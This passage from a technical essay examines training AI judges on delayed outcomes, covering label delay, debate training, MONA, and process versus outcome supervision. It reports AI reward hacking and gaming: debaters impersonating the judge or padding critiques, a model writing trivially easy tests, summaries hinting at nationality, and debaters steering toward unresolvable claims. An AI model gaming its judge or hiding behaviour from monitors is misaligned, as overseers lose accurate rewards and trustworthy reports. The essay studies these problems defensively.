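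Extra computing power didn't make up for the delayed labels. On the location task with a 100-step delay, updating the model up to eight times per step instead of once made almost no difference. On the landmark task, more updates kept improving accuracy, but the model with delayed labels was still less accurate than one with the same computing power and immediate labels. Given equal computing power, methods that learn from new images before their labels arrive did no better than waiting for the labels, apart from small gains on the yearbook photos.

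These were image classifiers, so the size of the losses may not carry over to AI judges. Shortening the delay doesn't always help. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that can retrain a model, raise an alert or restore an earlier version when the data change. Removing the label delay improved the system's overall results on one group of data streams and made them much worse on another.

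### Making old cases resemble new ones

The method in the last two columns of the table chooses which old cases to train on. For each new image, the model guesses a category, then trains on stored images with similar features that are known to belong to that category. A developer could likewise train a judge on old plans that resemble the ones it is about to assess. Comparing cases this way adds very little computation.

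The method works only if the old data contain suitable cases. Yearbooks from before the change had few long-haired boys to choose from, which may be why it recovered almost nothing there. Csaba and colleagues blame the small dataset and the difficulty of the task without prior knowledge of fashion. Weighting has the same limit. If a type of plan makes up half of today's cases but only 10 of 2,000 old ones, each of the ten needs a weight of 100, and half of the training depends on how those ten turned out. Wang and You warn that such weights become unstable when the data are changing. They instead infer provisional labels for new cases from similar ones and train a temporary copy of the model on those labels, while the main model learns only from real labels. But the provisional labels will be wrong if similar-looking plans now fail for a new reason.

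Correcting for a change in the base rate is simpler. If success has become rarer but successful and failed plans each look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds as the verdict's original odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old. In the replication challenge, where the base rate fell from 55% to 46%, a verdict of 70% would become about 62%.

The developer can estimate the new base rate of good plans, g, before any outcomes arrive. Suppose old labels show that the judge approves 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and it now approves 50% of all plans. Then 0.8g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.5, so g is 40%. But a policy trained against the judge may learn to make bad plans look good. If the judge then approves 50% of bad plans instead of 30%, its overall approval rate rises to 62%, and the same formula gives 64% for g when the true share is still 40%. Correcting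 the judge with this estimate would make it rate plans as more likely to be good, when it is already approving more of the bad ones.

### Re-scoring old cases

Running the current judge on an old case lets developers use the late label to correct that judge's errors instead of a retired version's. If the old judge gave a successful plan a 60% chance of success and the current one gives it 80%, the squared error to learn from is 0.04 instead of 0.16. FutureWorld can train on stored attempts because they are only a day old, but after a year a developer would need new ones. Each new attempt requires another run of the judge, and the original plan and evidence must be stored.

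Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a current judge can still score older models' answers. Judges trained from scratch on newer models' answers scored the older answers almost as well as judges trained on those older answers, with differences from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. Continuing to train an older judge on newer answers takes less compute, and Singh and colleagues say this nearly closed the gap for two of the three models. Their published scores for new questions don't support this claim, as both judges remained about 4 points behind.

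Re-scoring also risks leakage, because the current judge may have learned the outcome from more recent training text. *When Does Oversampling Help?* considers re-scoring cases whose outcomes are still pending, after other labels have improved the model. These outcomes can't leak because they haven't happened yet. But if the judge has trained on nearly three years of later news, its new forecast covers a much shorter period than the original three years.

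### Why discarding old labels defeats the purpose of waiting

The obvious remedy for drift is to give recent cases more weight, or to drop cases above a certain age. A case with a three-year delay is already three years old when its label arrives, so a developer who keeps only the last year's cases will discard it immediately. Gradual weighting keeps the case but still favors cases with shorter delays. The table shows how much a case counts on the day its label arrives if its weight halves every six months or every two years.

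| Delay | Weight halves every six months | Weight halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| One year | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Three years | 0.016 | 0.35 |

Under the six-month rule, 1,000 outcomes that took three years to arrive carry no more weight than 16 brand-new cases, so the judge learns almost entirely from questions that resolve quickly. Those questions may also differ in kind from slower ones, since *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) points out that the length of a delay carries information about the outcome, as it does for purchases in online advertising.

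Newer labels aren't necessarily better for training, even when every case has the same delay. On the landmark task, Csaba and colleagues' model became more accurate when they replaced the newest labelled images in each update with randomly chosen old ones. They think the newest batch made the model fit conditions that were already out of date.

A developer who still wants to favour recent cases can group cases by how long their outcomes took, favour the recent ones within each group, and give each group a fixed share of the training. The judge would keep its long-range evidence, although that evidence would still come from plans that much older models wrote. The judge could learn from it, for instance, how often large software projects overrun, but very little about whether the current agent follows instructions.

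## Delayed outcomes as labels for a debate judge

A judge that assesses ordinary plans is given new kinds of argument each time a developer releases a new model. In debate training, the arguments can change every few minutes because the models that write them are trained on the judge's verdicts.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue before a judge, which is usually weaker than they are, and the verdict determines both models' rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model called Alice solves a mathematics problem and another called Bob argues that the solution is wrong. The judge votes eight times. If six votes accept the solution, Alice gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

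### When honest argument is the best strategy

The hope is that debaters will earn more reward by being honest, because an opponent can point out the flaws in a false argument. Suppose Alice gets half of a set of hard problems right, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. If Alice adds a false claim that an expert has checked the answer, the judge accepts 80% of its solutions, right or wrong. Without Bob, Alice earns more reward by making the false claim. But if Bob points out that no expert checked the answer, and the judge then accepts only 40% of these solutions, Alice earns more by being honest.

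A systematic error in the judge can reverse this. If the judge favors long criticism, Bob might invent a long list of objections and get 70% of correct solutions rejected, compared with 10% if it argues honestly. Something like this happened in early versions of the mathematics experiment. Bob's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited each critique to 50–150 words. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

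Rare errors may matter too. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem and shows that a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns. It also describes cases where adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

Correcting the judge during training is therefore attractive. If later events show that it keeps accepting a certain kind of bad argument, the developer can retrain it to reject such arguments, so debaters no longer gain by making them.

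### Two experiments with immediate labels

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a debate judge on delayed outcomes, although a limited search of preprints since June 2025 could have missed one. The closest experiments use problems whose answers a program can check immediately.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge label answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, only the model that proposed the answer argued for it. The gains below are in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking among reviewed verdicts that were correct.

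| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

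The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, and the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on five pairs of models. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters for training because a policy learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

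That study trained neither the debaters nor the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, trained the debaters against a frozen judge and used the known answers only to measure the results. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without a critic, compared with 77.3% when an answer checker provided the reward directly. Debate's 2-point gain over training without a critic is probably less certain than the published statistics imply, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

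More importantly, accuracy held up under debate as training continued. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. By 30% of the way through training, Alice was impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of its solutions.

In the study's smaller experiment, where Bob trained on known answers, it learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well, but it was much slower to learn to convince the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict. This is a reason to use outcome labels to train the judge as well as the critic.

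*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) does train its debate judge, using labelled videos to teach it to recognise scams. A judge trained only on a teacher model's arguments may do badly on those of the debater used after training. The researchers therefore split the training videos in half, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the half it wasn't trained on. The judge learned from these debates as well as from the teacher's. A quarter of the training videos also appeared without any debate, so that the judge learned to assess the evidence directly. All the labels were available before training began.

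### The first label arrives after 18,000 updates

Suppose a developer updates the debaters 200 times a day and outcomes take 90 days to arrive. The debaters go through 18,000 updates before the judge gets its first corrective label, which is for a debate between the original, untrained models.

Many training runs would be over by then. If a run lasted 30 days and the debaters learned to exploit the judge as quickly as the mathematics model without a critic did, the trick would appear in about 90% of solutions by day 9. The first label would arrive on day 90. Human ratings have a milder version of this problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that developers usually collect ratings separately from training, so the ratings increasingly describe the behaviour of an older policy.

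A few dozen labels are enough to reveal a large error in the judge. But if the debaters first use a trick on day 60, the labels for it don't arrive until day 150, and by then the debaters may have found another trick.

A developer can avoid the wait by having the current debaters argue about questions that have already resolved, but this carries the same risk of leakage as it does with forecasting models.

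### Three ways to run the judge in the meantime

Nobody seems to have compared the following designs, so the case for each is reasoning from related results.

| Design | What it offers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the judge until a batch of outcomes arrives | The debaters' target doesn't move, and the developer can test it thoroughly | The debaters have 18,000 updates to find its errors |
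| Keep updating the judge on quicker signals, such as human ratings or market prices | The judge can lose some of its errors within days | The debaters exploit errors that the quicker signals share |
| Freeze the judge and check it regularly on a reserved set of resolved questions | The developer can see a fall in accuracy within a day | The resolved questions may differ from the new ones |

A frozen judge may stay accurate for longer in a debate than it would alone. In the mathematics experiment, its accuracy stayed about the same for most of training. But a weakened judge, with no private reasoning and shorter answers, became less accurate even with a critic present, though a rebuttal from Alice slowed the decline. A cautious developer could allow only 2,000 updates per batch of outcomes, which takes ten days, and then pause for the remaining 80 days. Training would then run at a ninth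 of its normal speed.

Quicker signals avoid that drawback but can hide the judge's errors. Suppose the debaters have two tricks, invented quotations and misleading statistics, and human raters notice only the quotations. If the developer retrains the judge on these ratings, the debaters will switch to misleading statistics. The judge will agree with the raters more often but may be wrong just as often. The researchers behind the mathematics experiment expect debate to scale to stronger models better than continual updates to a reward model would. Developers could combine the two, but training may become less stable, since that team already had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to train two players together.

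The reserved questions let a developer measure accuracy and so decide when to stop training, since continuing past the peak can be harmful. With 400 resolved questions, a fall in the judge's accuracy from 75% to 65% would be about three times its standard error. There is also some reason to think that tricks will show up on old questions. When the mathematics team trained on a fifth of the data, the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them did. The team suggests that a weakness in the judge may be much the same from one question to the next.

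The check loses its value if the developer uses it too often or trains on it. Suppose the developer tests 20 equally good versions of the system and keeps the one that scores highest. If their measurement errors are independent, that version will seem about 4 points better than it is. Shah and colleagues warn that training against a monitor may teach a model to hide bad behaviour. Likewise, debaters rewarded for doing well on the reserved questions could learn to recognise old questions by their dates and argue honestly only on those.

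The frozen judge and the regular checks work well together. The developer trains the models against a fixed judge, stops when the judge's accuracy on the reserved questions falls, and retrains the judge on the current models' debates about other resolved questions. The developer can then use new outcomes to check whether the judge's accuracy on old questions carries over to new ones.

### Moving the dispute to claims that never resolve

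Outcome labels can correct the judge only on claims that resolve. Suppose honest arguments win 55% of the time on any claim. Suppose also that misleading arguments win 60% of the time on claims that never resolve, but only 40% on claims that do, because the judge has learned from its mistakes on those. A debater can then do best by steering the dispute to a claim that never resolves and misleading the judge about it. For example, a model defending a hospital's plan might switch from arguing that waiting times will fall by June to arguing that the plan will strengthen the hospital's culture.

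If the share of debates that depend on resolvable claims falls from 80% to 20%, every 1,000 debates produce 200 labels instead of 800. The judge's measured accuracy could stay the same or rise, because the debates it gets wrong are no longer in the sample. Bail decisions hide outcomes in a similar way, but in debate the models being assessed determine which outcomes stay hidden.

This shift is a prediction that neither debate experiment tested, though the mathematics experiment showed a small step in that direction. Bob learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers, which moved the argument away from whether Alice's answer was right. These complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

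The simplest remedy is to fix a dated prediction before the debate starts and have the judge give a probability for that prediction alone. The debaters can still talk about culture, but the outcome will show whether the judge was right to be persuaded by those arguments. A policy that chooses its own plans could still favour plans whose results are hard to measure, so the developer should also choose the measure. Another remedy is to declare a draw when a dispute can't be resolved, but that may weaken training, since early versions of the mathematics experiment that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

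### Should the policy itself learn from outcomes?

So far only the judge has learned from outcomes. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes rewarding the policy itself for real consequences. It argues that a policy trained on opinions people give before seeing the outcome can't discover strategies that people undervalue. A health assistant could instead earn rewards based on a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor based on a student's exam results. People can still supply feedback by reporting outcomes. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

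They recognise that a single measure can be a bad goal. They propose a reward model that combines several measurements according to what the user wants, and that changes when users are unhappy with the results. They expect this to correct many bad rewards gradually, without guaranteeing perfect alignment. Gradual correction works best when the harm is visible and reversible. A user can complain about poor sleep within days, but may not connect an illness with advice from five years earlier.

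*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun for the research organisation Ought, argues for the opposite approach, in which people supervise the steps of a system's reasoning. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to learn from, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and its plan. Many important decisions also lack such a record, including policies whose effects take decades to appear.

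Stuhlmüller and Byun also object to outcome measures on safety grounds. These measures show whether things seem good, so it may be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt the measurement than to improve what it measures. They admit that training on final results nearly always does better on any one measure and has usually won in the history of machine learning. Developers would therefore be under pressure to give up process supervision even if it were safer.

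Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a way to keep long-term planning without rewarding the policy for distant results. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA bases the reward only on the action's immediate result and an overseer's advance estimate of how useful it will be later. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

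In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs passed them and failed a better set of tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on the held-back ones.

A policy trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult or impossible to learn AlphaGo's "Move 37" this way, since the move looked like a mistake to experts until later in the game. Silver and Sutton worry about the same limit. Farquhar and colleagues accept it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and think MONA is probably unnecessary for current ones.

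### Training only the judge on outcomes

A debate judge trained on outcomes is a compromise between these positions. The judge learns from the outcomes of past plans, but it sets the policy's reward for a new plan before that plan is carried out, so the policy can't raise the reward later by tampering with the result.

But outcomes can still affect the policy through the judge. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 plans for cutting waiting times. In 900, staff tried to treat people faster, and 60% of those plans met the target. The other 100 cut waiting times by sending patients home too soon, and 90% of them met the target. A judge that can distinguish the two kinds of plan will learn to give them 60% and 90% probabilities of success. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts will then learn to propose sending patients home early, although nobody rewarded the policy for an actual outcome.

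If the judge can't tell the plans apart, it gives both about 63%, and training doesn't favor either one. A judge that is better at telling them apart therefore passes on more of the pressure to meet the target. Debate could make this worse. If Bob truthfully objects that a plan works by sending patients home early, a judge trained only to predict the target should raise its verdict, because the objection is evidence that the plan will meet the target.

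The closest experimental evidence is another MONA experiment, in which a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected each one from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. MONA prevented this when a language model rated the summaries. But the hints returned when the researchers replaced that rating with an outcome, by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarding the summary if the decision was correct.

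This doesn't settle what would happen with a judge trained on past cases. The frozen copy showed the result of each new summary, so the policy could try new hints and be rewarded for any that worked. A judge trained on past outcomes can reward only the patterns it has already learned and others that resemble them. A direct test would train a judge on old summaries and the decisions that followed, freeze it, and train a new model on its scores. If changing an applicant's nationality then changed the loan decisions, the pressure would have passed through the judge.

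Retraining the judge would probably let new tricks through as well, but more slowly, because a trick has to appear in a plan that someone carries out, and its result has to arrive, before the judge can learn to favour it. Silver and Sutton suggest that waiting for real-world results may naturally slow AI self-improvement, and the 90-day delay would likewise slow the spread of new tricks. Once the judge has learned to favour a trick, the delay does little to slow its spread, because the policy can go through 18,000 updates before the next outcomes of its own plans arrive.

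Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a way to limit the pressure further. In their example of a business adviser, people first select actions that look good in advance, and predictions of long-term results are used only to choose among those that look about equally good. A hospital could likewise have staff reject any plan that endangers patients before the outcome-trained judge ranks the rest. Bob's objection about sending patients home early would then go to the staff, who have a reason to act on it. If they miss the danger, the judge will still rank that plan first.
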